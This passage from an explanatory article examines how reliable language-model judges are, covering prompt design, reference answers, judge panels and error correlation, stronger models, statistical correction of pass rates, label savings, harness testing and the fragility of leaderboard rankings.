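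The best result, 71.0% agreement, corresponds to a kappa of 0.549. People disagree about these answers too, so the other 29% of verdicts were not necessarily wrong. In the original MT-Bench study, two people agreed only 63% of the time when ties counted. A judge at 71% probably matches a person about as well as another person would, so a team could reasonably use it to compare two models over hundreds of questions, but it would be a poor basis for any decision that depends on a single verdict.

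Averaging over many questions also removes only random errors. Claude's preference for Markdown was +0.73 with the winning strategy, slightly higher than the +0.68 with the simple prompt. Reasoning in a single order lowered it to +0.49.

On LLMBar, where every pair has a better answer, the same strategy lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 83.5% to 76.5%. The scoring explains part of this. If a judge's verdict depends on the order in 20% of pairs, a single run gets about half of those pairs right by luck, which adds 10 points to its accuracy. Judging in both orders turns all of those pairs into ties, which LLMBar counts as errors. The judge is no worse at telling the answers apart, and a team could have a person decide the ties.

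A more detailed prompt can also change which errors a judge makes without changing how many. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges of 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the correct answer supplied. Accuracy averaged 96.5%, and the prompt rarely affected it much. But detailed prompts lowered the share of errors that were false positives (wrong answers marked correct) by 28.9 percentage points. If a judge errs on 3.5% of answers, this shift lowers the reported score by about 2 percentage points, because each false positive replaced by a false negative (a correct answer marked wrong) means two fewer answers marked correct.

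The 96.5% is probably too high. On 553 of the 600 answers, at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed, and the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth. Any mistake that nearly all the judges shared would therefore have counted as correct.

Prompt wording seems to matter less with stronger judges. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, the average scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 varied by less than one point across three prompts. No prompt fixed the problem in Yoruba, where 23% to 26% of the expected verdicts were invalid.

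### Reference answers

Without a reference answer, a judge has to work out the right answer itself. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) treats this kind of judging as solving the task again. *No Free Labels* (2025) found that judges without a correct reference agreed well with experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference answer. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human labels on a subset. The 85% is the largest effect they found, not a typical rate or the rate for each language.

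Judges still make mistakes when they have the answer key. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), two small judges graded 4,530 answers about solar cells. Without the key, neither could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. With it, Qwen 3 14B gave the correct verdict 88.4% of the time and Qwen 3 8B 85.0%, but they accepted 10.3% and 17.0% of the wrong answers. They marked 25.2% and 32.5% of all answers correct, while the published error rates imply that about 20% were.

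References work best when there is only one acceptable answer. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write a short reference for each question and asked decision models whether each answer agreed with it. On JudgeBench, this raised the accuracy of Jev 1.14 from 82.3% to 91.4%. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four answers and the tasks include following detailed instructions, it lowered Jev's accuracy from 81.7% to 75.4%. The prompt asked only about agreement with the reference, so an answer's other merits no longer counted.

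*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Giving the judge a reference raised its balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919 on 500 pairs, partly because the correct answers repeat the reference. On summaries, which can be good in many ways, a reference seemed to make the judge flag more correct sentences as errors, though under one of the two scoring methods the increase could be due to chance.

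An incomplete reference makes a judge too strict. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judging 624 answers against references led to 66 wrong rejections and 5 wrong acceptances. Most of the wrong rejections occurred where the reference left out an acceptable answer.

A wrong reference can do more damage. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested judges on the values that an AI agent enters when it uses a tool. When the researchers put a wrong value in the reference, acceptance of the correct value fell by 15 to 57 points on two benchmarks. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found nearly the opposite on factual questions, where judges often disregarded a reference that conflicted with their training. The results may differ because training can teach a model a country's capital but not which booking number belongs in a form. A judge that overrides references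 would catch some mistakes in an answer key, but it would also mark answers wrongly when a fact has changed since its training.

### Panels of judges

Voting helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of answers. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two judges err or all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If three judges each misjudge 20% of answers and their errors are independent, a majority vote cuts the error rate to 10.4%. The rate stays at 20% if all three always err on the same answers.

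Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real judges fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges would carry the same information:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. With r at 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1 / r, or about 2.6.

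The panel got 72.0% of 1,000 items right, while a panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have got about 94%. It beat its average member by about 4.5 points but its best member by only 0.2. On three other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Finding the best judge requires labelled examples, so a panel can still be a sensible choice for a team that has none. But unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks, since 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong.

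Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli included many items on which people disagreed and treated the majority of 100 human labels as correct. But ambiguity doesn't explain everything, because the nine judges still counted as only 2.7 independent judges on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Stronger judges can overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared panels on 300 answer pairs from a safety dataset and 400 from RewardBench, which covers tasks such as maths and factual questions.

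| Panel | Error correlation, RewardBench | Average judge, RewardBench | Majority vote, RewardBench | Average judge, safety | Majority vote, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 66% | 70.5% | 65% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 92% | 93.3% | 71% | 68.0% |
| Six leading and five small models | 0.19 | 78% | 91.5% | 67% | 71.3% |

Mixing strong and weak judges made their errors more independent, but the mixed panel was less accurate on RewardBench than the three leading models. It had the most accurate majority vote on the safety pairs, but its 3.3-point lead over those three models amounts to only 10 pairs.

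Wrong labels could account for some of the correlation. If 4 of every 100 labels are wrong, three perfect judges will all appear to fail on the same four items. Wrong labels matter more for judges that are right 92% of the time than for less accurate ones, because they make up a larger share of the apparent errors. Hossain and colleagues showed that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation among the small models, but they don't report this check for the leading models.

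Treating every vote as separate evidence can also produce false confidence. In repeated samples of 100 pairs from one category, a test that did so found a statistically significant winner in 79% of samples, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair as one observation.

Judges with different designs also make many of the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave the same rubric criteria to Jev, which writes no text, and to three inexpensive language models that reason before answering. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. The rate was 94.8% with each company's more expensive model.

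Human raters had disagreed about most of these cases, so many of the shared errors may be matters of judgment. The judges may also lack conventions that the raters knew. On essays by English learners, people put 36% of their ratings in the top two of five levels, while the three language models and both versions of Jev each put at most about 4% there. Voting can't correct strictness that all the judges share. No jury that Rao and Callison-Burch tried was significantly more accurate than its best member. Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to an inexpensive language model usually saved money, but it gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

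If all the judges lean the same way, changing the number of votes required can help more than adding judges. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, reports that 14 models recognised valid feedback over 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. At that rate, only about three of the 14 would object to a typical piece of invalid feedback, so a majority would rarely reject it. Majority voting lowered the worst-case error from 17.6% to 14.8%, while rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected lowered it to 2.8%. The right number of objections depends on how lenient the judges are, so a team would have to set it using its own labelled examples.

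### Stronger models

Newer and larger judges are much better at recognising correct answers, especially when they reason first. These are Subramanian's results from late 2026:

| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 | MT-Bench, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 65.6% | 67.3% | 72.3% | 81.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, with reasoning | 84.0% | 84.7% | 85.0% | not measured |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 82.6% |
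| GPT-5.6 | 84.4% | 87.8% | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | 89.6% | 87.8% | not measured |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | not measured |

Reasoning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on JudgeBench to about the same as that of GPT-5.6 with reasoning turned off. The smaller model took a median of nearly two minutes per verdict on a laptop. The judges also had nearly the same scores on MT-Bench.

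Vaugrante and Hagendorff, by contrast, found that reducing reasoning from medium to low affected neither accuracy nor leniency. The two results are compatible because Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges were given the correct answer and still reasoned a little, whereas a JudgeBench judge has to work out the answer itself. Extra reasoning probably helps most when the judge would otherwise have to guess.

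Stronger judges make several of the errors described in earlier sections less often. They generally contradict themselves less on negated questions and lose less accuracy on long coding transcripts, and the leading ones are almost never misled by a note claiming that an answer has been verified. Some newer judges rarely accept empty answers, although neither size nor written reasoning reliably prevented this error in older ones. Judges still have difficulty detecting omissions, even with extended reasoning, and listing the expected facts first helped more than rewording the prompt.

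Other failures show no clear improvement. Fake citations still change many verdicts by the leading judges, and equally capable judges differ widely in how much they favour their own answers. Of the judges Soumik tested, the most accurate on LLMBar also had the strongest preference for Markdown. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers, GPT-5.6 without reasoning was 11.3 points less accurate when the wrong answer was more elaborate than when the right answer was more elaborate.

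## How can a reported result be corrected for judge error?

No prompt, panel or stronger model removes all of a judge's errors, so a team also needs to measure them and allow for them when it reports a result. The team can correct an average, such as a pass rate, without knowing which verdicts are wrong.

### Correcting a pass rate

As described earlier, the observed rate combines the good and bad answers that a judge passes:

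observed rate = true positive rate × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. It accounts for both false positives and the cases a judge misses, while multiplying by precision, as the Coin Flip study did for attack success, accounts only for false positives.

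Suppose a judge passes 70% of a model's answers. On answers that people have labelled, it passes 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The true share of good answers is then (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 66.7%.

This judge's raw rate is too high when the true rate is below 80% and too low when it is above 80%. A strong model produces few bad answers for the judge to wrongly accept and many good ones for it to wrongly reject, so a model with a true rate of 90% would get a reported rate of 87.5%.

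The correction depends on error rates that may not hold for new material. Suppose the team measured the 20% on ordinary chat answers, but the judge passes 40% of the bad answers in the new material. The true rate is then (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or 54.5%, and the team's figure of 66.7% is 12 points too high. Sometimes an impossible result reveals the problem. With the original error rates, for example, an observed rate of 15% would give a corrected rate of −6.7%. Usually the result looks plausible, and the only real protection is to label a random sample of the new answers.

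If a judge is more accurate on some answers than on others, one pair of error rates won't describe them all. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both error rates into its estimate, and one version of the estimate allows them to differ between groups of answers.

A team can also get the error rates wrong by measuring them on the examples it used to improve the prompt. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends revising the prompt until the verdicts match human labels, then testing the judge on new inputs. The error rates for the correction should come from the new inputs. If tuning had cut the false positive rate to 10% on the original examples but left it at 20% elsewhere, using the 10% rate would give a corrected result of 70.6% instead of 66.7%.

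### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

The error rates are themselves estimates, usually from a few hundred labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include this uncertainty. Without their adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/b + t² × s(1 − s)/g] / (s − f)²

Here p is the observed rate over n verdicts and t is the corrected rate. s is the true positive rate measured on g good answers, and f is the false positive rate measured on b bad ones. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

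Suppose the 70% comes from 1,000 verdicts. People also label 300 other answers, chosen at random from the same material, and find 200 good and 100 bad. The judge passes 190 of the good ones and 20 of the bad ones.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | 70.0% | ±2.8 |
| Corrected, treating the error rates as exact | 66.7% | ±3.8 |
| Corrected, with uncertain error rates | 66.7% | ±5.8 |
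| The same, with unlimited verdicts | 66.7% | ±4.4 |
| The 300 human labels alone | 66.7% | ±5.3 |

The raw verdicts have the narrowest interval, but its lower end, 67.2%, is above the true rate. In simulations with a weaker judge, Lee and colleagues found that the raw interval almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

Dividing by (s − f)² makes the corrected estimate much less precise when the judge is weak. If the judge passed 70% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, the correction would multiply any error in the observed rate by five.

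The margins cover only chance variation in the samples. If the false positive rate on the new material is really 40%, the true rate is 54.5%, far below the corrected interval of 60.9% to 72.5%.

In this example, the 300 human labels alone give a slightly more precise estimate than the corrected judge with 1,000 verdicts. Lee and colleagues found that, even with unlimited verdicts, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time for its corrected estimate to be more precise than the human labels alone. The required accuracy is higher if the true rate is far from 50%.

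None of the seven judges placed on this scale reached the required accuracy on Chatbot Arena, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. It may be impossible for any judge to reach the required accuracy on human votes, since people on MT-Bench agreed with one another less than 85% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini did qualify on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons.

The correction still removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as labels, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. The intervals were wide, at 18 to 27 points on average, depending on the model.

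### Combining human labels with verdicts

The correction uses the 300 labels only to measure the judge's errors, although they also show directly that two thirds of the answers are good. Prediction-powered inference uses both kinds of information. It takes the judge's rate on the unlabelled answers and adds the gap between people and the judge on the labelled ones:

estimate = judge's rate on unlabelled answers + (human rate − judge's rate on labelled answers)

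The judge passed 210 of the 300 labelled answers, or 70%, while people passed 66.7%. The estimate is therefore 70% + (66.7% − 70%), or 66.7%, with a margin of ±4.6 points. A refined version of the method gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. The best weight reduces the margin to ±3.9 points, and in theory the margin with that weight is never wider than the one from the human labels alone.

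Prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction formula, but it requires labeled answers from the model being evaluated. Suppose the team reuses the 300 labels for a weaker model with a true rate of 20%, and the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge passes 35% of the new answers. The correction formula recovers 20%, but prediction-powered inference subtracts the old gap of 3.3 points and gives 31.7%.

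Lee and colleagues prefer the correction formula for this reason. The objection does not apply if the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being reported on, as prediction-powered inference normally assumes. Neither method works with old labels if the judge's error rates have changed.

Reusing one set of labels is especially risky when comparing models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends justifying this choice. Suppose two models both have an observed rate of 70%, but the judge passes 20% of the first model's bad answers and 24% of the second's. Applying the first model's correction to both gives 66.7% for each, although the second model's true rate is 64.8%. The paper also recommends reporting the difference in Youden's J between the models, with an interval.

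Labels from related tasks can help when a judge's errors are similar across the tasks. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a regression that used five human-labelled datasets to estimate each judge's error rates. The regression reduced the largest error to 1.2%, about half the largest error from the best voting rule for the 14 judges.

All these methods treat the human labels as the truth. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few for reproducible comparisons between models, and that capturing the range of opinion generally takes more than ten. When only the majority view matters, labelling many items with a few raters each works better. This approach suits a pass rate, because its margin of error depends mainly on the number of labelled answers.

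### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on any such method. If the judge is no better than the model it grades, its verdicts can at best halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision, no matter how many verdicts are collected.

The proof measures the judge by how often it agrees with the human label, and the model by its true pass rate. It assumes that the agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the pass rate. It also assumes that labels are yes-or-no, that the answers to label are chosen at random, and that the method is right on average and ignores the content of the questions.

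The largest possible saving is the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The table gives this maximum for the judge in the example, which always passes 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones.

| Model's true pass rate | Judge's agreement with people | Most labels the judge can save |
|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 90.0% | 60% |
| 90% | 93.5% | 46% |
| 95% | 94.3% | 33% |
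| 99% | 94.9% | 10% |

The judge agrees with people more often as the model improves, but saves fewer labels. Out of 1,000 answers from the best model, 10 are bad. The judge rejects 8 of them, along with about 50 good ones, so a rejected answer is still probably good. The 50% limit applies only to the last two rows, because in the others the judge's agreement is higher than the model's pass rate.

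Tests on real models mostly stayed within the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, using leading 2024 models as judges cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when they judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, using GPT-4 as the judge cut the number by nearly half for some models, but never by more than half. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little.

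A judge can reduce labeling more if judging is much easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades could in theory save up to three quarters of the labels. A good reference answer or a specific criterion may make a judge this accurate. The hardest case is a new model that outperforms every available judge, which is also when people most want to evaluate with few labels.

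### Testing a judge before use

Labelled sets of ordinary answers may contain few of the faults that matter most, so a team should also test the judge on altered answers. The Judge Reliability Harness, which Dev and colleagues built at the research organisation RAND, automates much of this testing. A language model alters existing answers, a second model can check that each alteration has the intended effect, and a person can accept, edit or reject it.

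They tried the harness on four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. FORTRESS and HarmBench contain harmful requests, and Persuade contains school essays marked from 1 to 6. The table shows how often, on average, the judges gave the expected verdict.

| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | Persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer repeated | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Layout changed (three tests) | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
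| Paraphrased | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Made longer | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Verdict should reverse | 50.0% | 63.3% | not run |

The first row casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that layout changes do more harm than changes of wording. On Persuade, the judges gave the expected mark to only 37.5% of the unchanged essays, so a similar score after a layout change doesn't show that the layout caused the errors. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing lowered the score much more than layout changes did. To isolate the effect of a change, a tester should compare each verdict with the same judge's verdict on the original answer.

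Each test also had only about ten items. If a judge gets 8 of 10 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. With 100 items, the margin would be about 8 points either way. The harness is therefore more useful as a tool than these results are for choosing a judge.

For AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, the harness edited 16 transcripts to add violations. People had to correct 14 of them before the test, mainly because the editing model's safety training interfered with the edits, so automatic tests of safety judges may need a lot of human checking. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, gave the expected verdict on 11 of the 16 transcripts, while the other three judges did so on 14.

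A simpler test is to have the judge compare two identical answers, as described earlier. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) calls any verdict other than a tie "dark current", after the signal that a light sensor produces in the dark. The paper recommends that an audit also examine how the judge responds to irrelevant changes and to real differences, how often it declines to choose, and how much harm its errors cause in use. A good result on identical answers is not enough, because a judge may still favour one position when the answers differ.

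*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes advice that Google published in October 2026. Google recommends repeating each verdict to check that it is stable, measuring agreement with experts after correcting for chance, and using several judges, each of which may grade a single criterion. It also suggests comparing at least two models to detect problems without immediate human review.

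Agreement between models is weak evidence that a verdict is correct, because judges often make the same mistakes. Stable verdicts are also weak evidence, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time. Lagonsin's account doesn't mention tests with planted errors, but a team could add them using the harness.

A team also has to repeat the measurements when it changes the judge or the prompt. *LLJ Cards* (2026) proposes recording the model's version, the date of access, the settings, the prompt and how the final score is computed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) adds whether the software could read each verdict and what it did if it couldn't. Counting unreadable verdicts as fails lowers the reported pass rate. If 5% of verdicts are unreadable, a model that passes 70% of the rest gets a reported rate of 66.5%.

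### Rankings that depend on a few verdicts

Judge error matters more for leaderboards than for single pass rates, because the top models' scores are often very close. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 95% agreement can shift a model's score by up to 5 points in either direction. In the worst case, two models' scores must differ by more than 10 points for their ranking to be reliable.

A judge that uses its own answers as the answer key can reverse the ranking of models that are better than it is. Whenever a better model correctly answers a question the judge got wrong, the judge marks that answer wrong, so the model that gets the most of these questions right receives the lowest score.

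A ranking can also be fragile without any such bias. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), researchers at MIT and IBM looked for small sets of verdicts whose removal would change the top-ranked model. They used an approximation to find the most influential verdicts, then removed them and recalculated the ranking exactly. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* gives these results:

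| Ranking | Verdicts removed | Total verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, language-model judges | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-Bench | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the two human votes, GPT-4-0125-preview surprisingly lost once to Vicuna-13b and once to StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Removing those votes moved it ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview. The ranking method estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, so a loss to a much weaker opponent counts heavily.

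The researchers attribute MT-Bench's greater stability to its carefully written questions and expert raters. The wide gap between GPT-4 and most of the other five models may also have helped.

These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the most influential verdicts. Removing nine verdicts at random would rarely change the leader. The judge-based result shows that the top two models were almost tied, so a judge's slight preference for one model's formatting could easily have decided which came first. A leaderboard that reported margins of error would show such models as tied.
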